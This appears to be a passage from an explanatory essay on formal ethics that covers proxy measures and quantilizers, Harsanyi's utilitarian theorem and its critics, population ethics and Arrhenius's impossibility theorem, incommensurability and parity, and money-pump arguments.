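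Another reply is that people can revise a measure as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if, at each stage, the person in charge lists the goods in which a little more effort would add the most value. If nobody wastes resources and she revises the list often enough, each small rise in the measure is also a rise in value. But she has to know which goods currently matter most, and she cannot learn that from the measure. Revising a formula therefore relies on someone's judgement of value from outside it. People also forget to review their measures. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had lost sight of that goal.

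People can also pursue a measure less aggressively. Suppose the city starts by spending 9 of its 12 units on the fourth good. Value is the product of all four amounts, and the measure is the product of the first three. At each step, officials take three units from the fourth good and add one to each of the others.

| Amounts of the four goods | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 9 |
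| 2, 2, 2, 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 64 | 0 |

The first two steps do a lot of good, and the third destroys all of it. The measure rises at every step, so officials who watched only the measure would have no reason to stop at 27.

Cross and colleagues favour methods that limit in advance how hard a system pursues its target. One is the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which chooses at random from a top share of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. At the railway junction, choosing from the top half would still cause a crash half the time. If there were a thousand options and one disastrous option was mistakenly scored near the top, choosing from the top tenth would lead to disaster only once in a hundred choices.

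The city could instead guarantee a minimum of the fourth good. If officials had to keep 2 units of it, they would divide the other 10 equally among the listed goods, and the outcome would be worth about 74 instead of 0. Setting this minimum would require knowing that the fourth good matters, but not how much it is worth compared with the others.

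## Adding up well-being across people

Most choices a city makes leave some people better off and others worse off. Utilitarians compare the results by adding up everyone's well-being, but for a long time they gave little argument for adding. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves notes that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but never tried to justify summing in particular. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a justification that is still the best formal case for the utilitarian sum. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) complain that ethicists have largely neglected it because of the mathematics.

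### Expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument is about prospects, which give each possible outcome a probability. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The traveller who placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff was using this formula. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of prospects fits the formula, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes, if it meets four conditions. It must be complete and transitive, like any ranking that has a utility function, and it must meet two conditions about gambles:

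1. Independence: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.
2. Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and some other gamble between them is worse than Q.

Someone who gives promises strict priority over comfort violates continuity, because she would not accept even a tiny chance of a broken promise for more comfort.

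Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but his theorem is easier to connect with ethics if we read it as being about what is better. It then has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her meets the four conditions.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall meets them too.
3. Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

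"Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out. The conclusion is that we can choose a utility scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher sum of people's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with an example. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.6. By the same method, a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. We also need a moral scale for how good outcomes are overall, which is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

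1. Let *w* be the moral value of the outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects matter, by ex ante Pareto. So an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6*w*.
2. Let *v* be the value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.5*v*.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the *joint* toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the *split* toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry.
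4. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so ex ante Pareto makes the tosses equally good. If *x* is the value we are looking for, then ½*x* + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.6*w* + ½ × 0.5*v*, so *x* = 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*.

The moral value is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. Repeating the last two steps with bananas for both gives *w* + *v* = 1. If Ann and Bob are equally well off with a banana and equally well off with a coconut, impartiality requires *w* and *v* to be equal, so each is ½ and *x* is 0.55.

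The argument derives the claim that moral value is a sum, rather than assuming it. The adding comes from the way probabilities combine, and ex ante Pareto extends it from one person's chances to several people's fruit. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise, and the comparison of the two tosses is a good place to look. The joint toss leaves Ann and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, but the split toss always leaves one with a coconut and the other with something better. People who think inequality is bad in itself can reject ex ante Pareto by saying that the joint toss is better, even though it is no better for Ann or for Bob.

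Ex ante Pareto is also hard to defend when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob bet their houses against each other on a football match, each sure of winning. Both think the bet improves their prospects, but that is poor evidence that it does any good. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold for risk but do not extend to uncertainty in the ordinary sense. A defender can restrict the theorems to agreed or correct probabilities, which seems fair if the aim is to find out what is good rather than to settle disagreements about probabilities.

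### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, but Harsanyi's numbers represent how good gambles are for people, and Sen saw no reason why those numbers had to match amounts of well-being. John Weymark later stated the objection formally. A person's utility must rise whenever her well-being does, but need not rise in proportion.

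Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If Ann and Bob each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, the sum is √10, or about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would call them equally good, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is equal. Philosophers call ranking outcomes by the sum of these utilities prioritarianism, because a gain in well-being counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. A prioritarian of this kind can accept all of Harsanyi's premises.

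However, Harsanyi's theorem ties inequality to risk. On the square-root scale, a guaranteed well-being of 5 is better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or 0, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √10 is about 1.58. The same curve favours equality between people and caution within one life. So someone who accepts the premises has to be a utilitarian if she thinks it is just as good for Ann to gamble double or nothing with her well-being, and a prioritarian if she thinks Ann should play safe. Most people probably think Ann should play safe, which is awkward for utilitarians.

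Greaves answers Sen by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for his objection to apply. She imagines people moving cubic packages through doorways of different widths. They can all tell which of two packages is bigger, but if someone says that hers is "twice as big", she might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. The ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that the early utilitarians' talk of well-being was similar, in that they could say which of two lives was better for a person but had no settled way to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, they had no precise measure of well-being for Harsanyi to overlook, and he was entitled to use gambles to supply one.

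The other ways of measuring well-being also depend on assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, a year in poor health counts for a quarter of a year in good health. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, which someone might deny. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe a method with fewer assumptions, which asks directly whether moving from outcome A to outcome B is a bigger improvement than moving from C to D. If people can make such judgements reliably, Sen's question has an answer, though it might not support utilitarianism.

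Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) argue more directly in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being and has no view about how to rank gambles. They then assume that she can extend her ranking to gambles without breaking any of Harsanyi's conditions. It follows that her measure of well-being is also a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measure, and that anyone who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by her sum or a weighted version of it. But she cannot extend her ranking in that way if utility is the square root of well-being, so Sen's supporters can reject the assumption. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he still finds no compelling moral reason to treat the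 theory's numbers as the measure of well-being.

Greaves's reply seems to keep the word "utilitarianism" by giving up part of the doctrine. Suppose we measure well-being by gambles, and Ann should play safe. Then what we used to call 5 and 10 become 2.24 and 3.16, and the sum favours the equal outcome. The utilitarian and the prioritarian now make the same choices but describe them differently. Harsanyi has shown that, if his premises are true, moral value is a sum of *something*. That is a real result, but it does not show how much a rich person's last unit of comfort is worth compared with a hungry person's first meal.

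### Tossing a coin for the prize

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked one of the premises. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single prize that cannot be divided. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Toss for it | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |

The utilities sum to 1 in every cell, so the two options have the same expected total. But many people think it is better to toss the coin, because that gives Bob a chance. The disagreement matters more if the prize is a kidney.

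Diamond objected to the premise that the *overall* ranking meets the conditions of expected utility theory. One of these conditions, independence, implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize, we can replace one outcome with the other on tails without making the prospect better or worse. Diamond thought independence was sensible for one person's choices but not for choices among people, because a prospect can be unfair to someone only when more than one person is involved.

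The usual reply is that the table leaves out the unfairness to Bob. If you give Ann the prize without tossing the coin, Bob goes without it and is also denied a fair chance of getting it. If that is bad for him, his number should be lower in the top row than under heads in the bottom row. The expected total then favours the coin, which agrees with the common verdict and is consistent with the theorem.

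The reply has two weaknesses. First, Bob may never learn that there was a prize, and then someone who thinks well-being depends only on experience cannot lower his number. A critic can instead say that unfairness makes the outcome worse without making it worse *for* Bob, but then goodness no longer depends only on well-being. Second, Harsanyi's proof mixes outcomes freely into new gambles, but nobody can bring about "Bob loses after a fair toss" for certain, without a toss. The theorem would need a version that avoids such impossible prospects.

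Diamond's view also has a difficulty. Suppose the coin lands heads. You can now give Ann the prize or toss again, which looks like the original choice, so if tossing was better then, it seems it should be better now. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has already had his chance. That seems right, but it means that the value of giving Ann the prize depends on what happened earlier, so they too have to include more than who gets the prize in their description of the options.

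### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made a more general complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought people arrive at the utilitarian sum by taking a sensible rule for one person's life and applying it to society. Robert Nozick agreed in 1974, writing that there is no "social entity" that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

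Suppose a visit to the dentist costs Ann 2 units of pain today and saves her 10 next year. She has good reason to go. Now suppose that Ann's 2 units would save *Bob* 10. For a utilitarian the arithmetic is the same. The objection can be set out like this:

1. A smaller loss within one life is justified by a larger gain because the person who bears the loss also gets the gain, which compensates her.
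2. If Ann bears the loss and Bob gets the gain, nothing compensates Ann.
3. So the justification that applies within one life does not apply between lives.
4. Utilitarians justify losses to some people by larger gains to others, and have no other justification to offer.
5. So utilitarians impose losses on people without justification.

Derek Parfit accepted the premise about compensation, but replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a burden on one person can still be morally *outweighed* by a benefit to another. If Ann can save Bob's life by ruining her coat, she should obviously do it, even though nobody compensates her. So compensation cannot be the only thing that justifies a loss. Rawls needs to agree, because he would have the better-off accept less than they could otherwise have for the sake of the worst-off. The fourth step is therefore false as it stands. Utilitarians can justify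 Ann's loss on the grounds that Bob's pain matters as much as hers and is greater.

Critics can fall back on the weaker claim that losses and gains to different people do not simply cancel out. They may then give priority to the worst-off, as Rawls did, or hold that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, as Nozick did. The fact that people are separate does not determine which of these quite different views is right, and it does not by itself rule out adding up well-being across people.

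Parfit also had a more radical reply. He argued that what makes someone the same person over time is only physical and psychological connections, such as memory and character, which hold to varying degrees. The boundary between two lives is then less deep than we tend to think, so it matters less morally. But if Ann at seventy is only loosely connected to Ann at twenty, perhaps the young Ann's sacrifices for the old one raise questions of fairness too. Parfit saw this, and thought that principles of fairness might apply more widely but carry less weight. His point about outweighing is more convincing, partly because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of personal identity.

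Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) answers a different version of the objection, which says that utilitarians care only about total well-being and value people only as containers for it, much like the petrol tanks in Sen and Williams's comparison. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person's well-being separately, as an end in itself, and still think she should do whatever produces the most well-being. To show the difference, he compares how someone should feel about two choices. A sensible person offered either of two ten-pound notes is indifferent, since only the money matters. But someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers should be torn, because saving one does not replace what is lost when the other dies.

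This seems a full answer to the charge about containers. A utilitarian who thinks this way regrets Ann's loss for Ann's sake, even when Bob's gain is larger. But she still imposes the loss, so the answer won't persuade anyone who objects to what utilitarians *do*.

Harsanyi had another argument that fits Rawls's description better. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she satisfies expected utility theory, she will rank societies by a sum of utilities. Ann's loss and Bob's gain then become the bad and good results of a single person's gamble. Rawls used a similar device but gave his choosers a rule that protects the worst position. The theorem with the fruit involves no such observer, and each of its premises treats Ann and Bob as two people. Someone who finds the separateness of persons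 decisive still has to reject one of those premises or agree with Sen about the numbers.

### Equal well-being, different outcomes

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, ex ante Pareto implies that they are equally good overall. Sen attacked welfarism in *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979) with an example of two people, one hungry and the other with plenty to eat. The state could transfer some food to the hungry person, or it could leave the food where it is and let the hungry person, who is a sadist, torture the other.

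| | Hungry person | Well-fed person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Food transfer | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Torture | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers, so a welfarist has to call them equally good. A welfarist who thinks the transfer is better than doing nothing must therefore say the same of the torture. Sen's point does not depend on adding up well-being. A prioritarian, or someone who looks only at the worst-off person, also has to treat the two rows alike, because no rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish them.

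The numbers already include all the effects on these two people, and the example involves nobody else, so a utilitarian cannot reply that torture would have further bad effects. Harsanyi's own answer was to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice, from the calculation. If we ignore the sadist's gain, his level in the last row goes back to 4. The total is then 12, and torture is worse than doing nothing.

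That gives the right verdict, but no longer because of the amount of well-being. The sadist enjoys himself as much as before, and Harsanyi excludes that enjoyment because of what the sadist enjoys. The exclusion also covers only some cases. A thief who steals food because he is hungry has no malice towards his victim, and we could describe a theft that leaves everyone with the same well-being as a lawful transfer would. A consequentialist who objects to the theft must give direct weight to rights or to how the outcome came about. Her theory can still be exact, since she can put a number on a violated right, but she needs an account of which rights people have and how much each one counts.

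### When the number of people varies

The discussion so far, like Harsanyi's theorem, assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. The theorem therefore gives no support for ranking outcomes by total well-being when a choice affects how many people there will be. Maximising total well-being and maximising average well-being agree when the population is fixed, but they can rank outcomes differently when its size varies.

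Suppose population A has one million people, each at a well-being of 100, and population Z has 200 million people, each at 1. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so lives in Z are just worth living. Parfit imagined such lives as containing little besides Muzak and potatoes. Total well-being is 100 million in A and 200 million in Z, so a utilitarian who maximises the total must judge Z better.

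Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives (A), some much larger population with lives barely worth living (Z) would be better, other things being equal. Raising the quality of life in A doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a large enough Z would still have more total well-being.

Averaging avoids this, since the average is 100 in A and 1 in Z, but it has bad results in other cases. If a world contains only one person, who suffers terribly at −100, adding a second person at −98 raises the average to −99, so averaging implies that the world has improved.

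Another proposal is to subtract a fixed amount, called the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding. With a critical level of 10, A is worth 90 million and Z is worth −1,800 million. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that this proposal can make it better to add people in torment than people whose lives are worth living. A life at 1 is worth living but counts as −9, so adding ten million such lives lowers the total by 90 million. Adding one million people in torment at −50 lowers it by only 60 million.

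Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows that this problem also arises for people who don't add up well-being. Parfit starts with A and adds 199 million people at 0.5, who live somewhere else and affect nobody. It is hard to see how that makes things worse, since their lives are worth living and nobody loses anything. He then brings everyone to 1. The result seems better than the previous population, because it has more equality, a higher total and a higher average. This result is Z, so someone who accepts both steps cannot say that A is better than Z.

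### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

One might escape from Parfit's argument by denying that adding good lives never makes things worse. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011), Arrhenius replaces that assumption with weaker ones. His theorem uses five conditions, all with the proviso that other things are equal:

1. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same well-being and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
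2. General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living, that makes up for one person being slightly worse off, whatever that person's level.
3. Non-Elitism: one person may be slightly worse off if that lets enough people rise from a lower level to join her. The result is at least as good.
4. Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of people, at some level of suffering, such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
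5. Weak Quality Addition: for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Part of the proof applies Non-Elitism repeatedly. Each application permits only a small loss to one person, but after many applications any number of well-off people can fall to a much lower level, as long as enough people rise to it. This plays the same role as the levelling step in Parfit's argument.

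Weak Quality Addition is the condition that total utilitarians violate. They have to say that a population of a million people in agony at −100 and 201 million people at 1 is better than a population of a million people at 100, because its total well-being is 101 million rather than 100 million. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A person could accept the original Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for instance because she thinks suffering counts for more than happiness.

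The theorem applies to hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists alike, because it does not depend on any particular account of well-being. It also allows gaps in the ranking, so leaving some populations unranked is not enough to satisfy the conditions. A pluralist who cares about liberty as well as well-being faces the same problem in every case where liberty is equal. Someone who relies on judgement and has never written down a principle must also reject at least one of the conditions if her judgements form a ranking. The result therefore counts against the idea that a theory could deliver every verdict people find compelling, but it gives no advantage to those who would do without a theory.

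Philosophers disagree about what to give up. J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have all argued for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Dean Spears, commenting online on Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), urged people to stop writing as though a satisfactory theory had to avoid it. Thornley agreed that a theory could imply it and still be satisfactory. One reason to accept the conclusion is that our intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable. It is easier to picture a single dull life than 200 million people who are each glad to be alive. But a total utilitarian must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and it is harder to attribute our aversion to that to a failure of imagination.

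Defenders of critical levels give up Weak Non-Sadism. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a range of critical levels instead of a single one, which makes many of the troublesome pairs of populations incommensurable. Arrhenius objects that a population in torment would then be incommensurable with some large population of people whose lives are worth living, when the tormented population is clearly worse.

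Knutsson rejects the assumption that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's suffering, and says that Arrhenius's theorems are therefore no threat to views like his. The principles he rejects include General Non-Extreme Priority, which allows one suffering person to be made slightly worse off so that others can move from barely good lives to excellent ones. Many people will share his reaction if the person is already in agony, but it is harder to share if the extra suffering is a pinprick and a billion people benefit.

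Parfit once suggested that losing the best things in life is a change for the worse even if it brings a larger total benefit. Someone who agrees can reject Non-Elitism, because at some step on the way down from A the last great music disappears. They must then say that a slight fall in well-being at that step matters more than raising any number of people from a much lower level.

A few philosophers would rather give up transitivity. Z could then be better than the enlarged population, and the enlarged population no worse than A, without Z being at least as good as A. Arrhenius argues in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that this does not avoid the problem, because versions of the theorems can be proved without transitivity.

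These disputes may matter less in practice than in theory. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that every plausible way of ranking populations in fact favours the same climate policy. If cutting emissions makes future people better off and also leaves room for more of them, total and average well-being both rise. A government could then set climate policy without knowing which of the five conditions is false, but it would need to know before judging a policy that made the population larger and poorer.

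## Whether goods can be compared on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem starts from complete rankings. Many pluralists deny that rankings of lives or outcomes are complete, because goods such as friendship and knowledge seem too different to weigh against each other. This objection combines three claims, and each needs its own argument:

1. Plurality: there are several basic goods.
2. No common unit: no single quantity measures how much each good adds to a life or an outcome.
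3. Incommensurability: in some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good.

Different kinds of goods can still be commensurable. A pluralist who holds that a unit of knowledge is always worth two units of pleasure can give every life a total and rank any two. A ranking can also be complete without a common unit. Someone who puts liberty first and uses comfort only to break ties has no rate of exchange between them, and Debreu showed that a utility function may not be able to represent her preferences, but she can still rank every pair of outcomes.

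Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses fruit to illustrate that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between goods. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Another may have no preference between the bundles but not be indifferent either. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, so that difference cannot explain why the bundles are incommensurable for only the second.

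### Berlin and Raz

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of pluralism in political philosophy, argued in a 1958 lecture that people have many ultimate ends and that these ends conflict. Anyone who has to choose between liberty and equality will lose something of real value either way, and no formula reconciles the two. Berlin clearly believed that values are plural and share no common unit, but it is less clear that he accepted incommensurability as defined here. In a later essay he wrote that people have to set priorities among their values in particular situations, though no priority is final. A person can judge one policy better than another in a particular case without a formula that covers every case.

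Joseph Raz defended incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that when two options are incommensurable, reason favours neither, and a person may choose either without making a mistake. He also thought some relationships depend on a refusal to compare, so that someone who would consider selling a friendship does not understand what friendship is and cannot really have friends.

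That may well be true of friendship, but the refusal does not show that friendship and money cannot be ranked. A woman who is offered money to abandon a friend and refuses may think the friendship is better than the money, or that even considering the offer would damage the friendship.

### A slightly better-paid career

Raz's more general argument does not depend on any special feature of friendship. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) sets it out using a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. She then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

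1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the philosophical career.
4. So the original legal career and the philosophical career are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

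Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. One objection is that one of the careers may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. Chang replies with a case about taste. Someone tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted all three drinks, so it is hard to see what she could fail to know about how they taste to her.

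Careers are different because nobody knows everything about how they would go. Chang describes a hiring committee that has thoroughly studied the published work of two philosophers and concludes that neither shows more talent. She says the members have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. A sceptic can answer that their methods may be too coarse to detect a small difference. But if the members would still hesitate were one candidate's work noticeably better than it is, the sceptic would have to claim that they had missed quite a large difference, which is harder to believe.

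An abstract version of the argument does not rely on a verdict about any particular pair. A legal career could pay so badly that it is worse than the philosophical one, and a high enough salary would make it better. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, there must be some salary at which it is neither. But if the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better, contrary to the assumption.

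### Parity

It is tempting to conclude that the two careers cannot be compared. Chang thinks this conclusion assumes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. She argues that there is a fourth relation, being *on a par*, and that many hard cases are examples of it. Her main argument concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Neither artist is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
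2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is plainly more creative.
3. A series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly, in a single respect of creativity.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next. So small a difference cannot turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones.
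5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be related in a fourth way.

Chang admits that small differences sometimes affect comparability. Suppose we refuse to weigh one person's well-being against another's, and call a state better only if someone gains and nobody loses. We then cannot compare a state in which you have 10 and I have 9 with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. But if your 9 rises to 10, the second state becomes better than the first. Chang therefore limits her principle to cases in which we can balance the relevant considerations against one another. This gives her opponents a reply, because someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable may well deny that we can balance musical creativity against sculptural creativity so finely.

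The chaining argument also resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain must be a heap. The usual explanation is that "heap" is vague and has borderline cases, so repeating a seemingly harmless step through them leads to a false conclusion. Chang doubts that "comparable" is vague, because things do not seem to be more or less comparable.

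The philosopher Luke Elson argued in 2014 that this defence fails and that Chang faces a dilemma. If "comparable" is vague, her argument is most plausibly another version of the paradox of the heap. If it is precise, comparability stops at an exact point in any series that contains both comparable and incomparable pairs, so someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to accept that a small difference never affects comparability. Elson's objection seems right, and it leaves the chaining argument with little force against anyone who does not already believe in parity, though it does not show that parity is impossible.

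### Broome's vagueness view

In 1997, John Broome explained the hard cases differently. He thinks it is neither true nor false that one career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. His argument relies on what he called the *collapsing principle*, according to which, if it is false that *y* is better than *x* but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better. He reasons that even the slightest advantage is enough to make one thing better than another.

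To see how the argument works, compare the philosophical career with a row of legal careers arranged by salary:

1. Suppose there is a middle zone of salaries at which it is simply false that the legal career is better and simply false that the philosophical career is better.
2. "Better" is vague, so the upper edge of this zone should be blurred. At some salaries just above it, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better.
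3. At those salaries it is false that the philosophical career is better, because the legal career pays more than the ones in the zone.
4. By the collapsing principle, the legal career is then better, which contradicts the second step.

So either the zone has sharp edges or it does not exist. Broome thinks sharp edges are implausible and concludes that the cases in the middle are all vague.

Erik Carlson objects that the collapsing principle itself is doubtful, especially when it is vague what counts towards being better. Suppose two composers are equally creative in every respect that clearly matters, but only one was famous in her lifetime, and it is vague whether fame is part of creativity. Then it is false that the obscure composer was more creative, and neither true nor false that the famous one was. The collapsing principle implies that the famous composer was definitely more creative.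 But that would mean fame definitely counts towards creativity, which contradicts the assumption that this is vague.

Chang objects to Broome's conclusion on the grounds that people resolve the two kinds of case differently. Suppose Jack and Jill have to sort a borderline man into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile, and nothing depends on the result. They could toss a coin, and if they disagreed there would be nothing to argue about. If they had to decide whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, a coin toss would not answer the question. Their disagreement would be substantive, and they could give reasons for their views. Chang grants that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to real argument, but thinks anyone who appeals to it has to explain it.

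This difference is real, but it may come from the subject rather than from a fourth relation. People care about the right answer to a moral question, so they look for reasons even in borderline cases. The choice between incommensurability, parity and vagueness may matter little for a formal theory, because all three imply that no single utility function correctly represents how the careers compare. Such a function is possible only on the view that the careers have a true ranking we don't know.

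### A set of utility functions

A theorist who gives up a single utility function can use a set of them. Suppose there are two goods, income and interesting work, and a career in philosophy scores (3, 7) while one in law scores (7, 3). Let *w* be the weight on income and 1 − *w* the weight on interesting work. Philosophy is then worth

3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*,

and law is worth 3 + 4*w*. Suppose no weight is uniquely correct, but every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. One career is better than another if it has a higher value at every acceptable weight.

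| Career | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (3, 7) | 5.8 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Law (7, 3) | 4.2 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Better-paid law (7.2, 3) | 4.26 | 5.1 | 5.94 |
| Teaching (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Philosophy is worth more than law at low weights and less at high ones, so neither is better. They are not equally good either, because better-paid law is worth more than law at its original pay at every weight, but is not worth more than philosophy at a weight of 0.3. The theory therefore gives the same verdicts as the small-improvement argument while remaining exact. It also implies that enough extra pay would make law better than philosophy, which happens once law's income score rises above about 12.3.

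Broome finds such a sharp threshold implausible. He could use the same set of weights but interpret it differently. When some weights rank law higher and others don't, a believer in incommensurability says it is false that law is better, while Broome says it is neither true nor false.

The two interpretations lead to different results when there is risk. Suppose a fair coin decides between philosophy and law. At every weight the toss has an expected value of ½(7 − 4*w*) + ½(3 + 4*w*) = 5, while teaching is worth 4.9, so the toss is better than teaching. But the toss can only lead to philosophy or law, and neither is better than teaching. This violates Negative Dominance, the condition that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

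*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, they cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence, the condition on mixing gambles that Harsanyi needed. The paper recommends looking for a decision theory without independence. Broome's interpretation avoids the conflict, because at every weight either philosophy or law is worth at least 5. So one of the two beats teaching however we make "better" precise, though it is not determinate which. This seems to be an advantage of the vagueness view.

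Sets of utility functions are also harder to justify from basic conditions than single functions. *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that when both probabilities and values may be imprecise, a theorist who drops completeness from the standard conditions must also strengthen one of the others.

### The money pump

Some philosophers argue that a person with incomplete preferences is irrational because she can make herself worse off through choices she is free to make. Suppose Ann has the preferences in the table above and may take any option that is not worse than an alternative. She has been offered the better-paid job in law.

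1. She swaps it for the job in philosophy, which is not worse.
2. She then swaps philosophy for the ordinary job in law, which is not worse than philosophy.
3. She now has a job that is worse than the one she started with, and nobody forced or deceived her.

Someone could also charge her a small fee for each swap, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. A person with a complete and transitive ranking would never end up this way by taking only swaps she did not think worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims there are compelling arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, three conditions of expected utility theory.

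The main reply is that Ann can adopt one more rule, never to accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid legal job, she may keep the philosophy job but may not take the ordinary legal one. The rule blocks the money pump without filling the gaps in her preferences, since she could just as well have kept the better-paid legal job at the start.

Defenders of the argument respond that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available, and Ann's past offers are gone. This substantive assumption is open to doubt because, in Diamond's coin example, it seemed relevant that Bob had already had his chance, even though that chance was gone too. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the general point that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may well be false.

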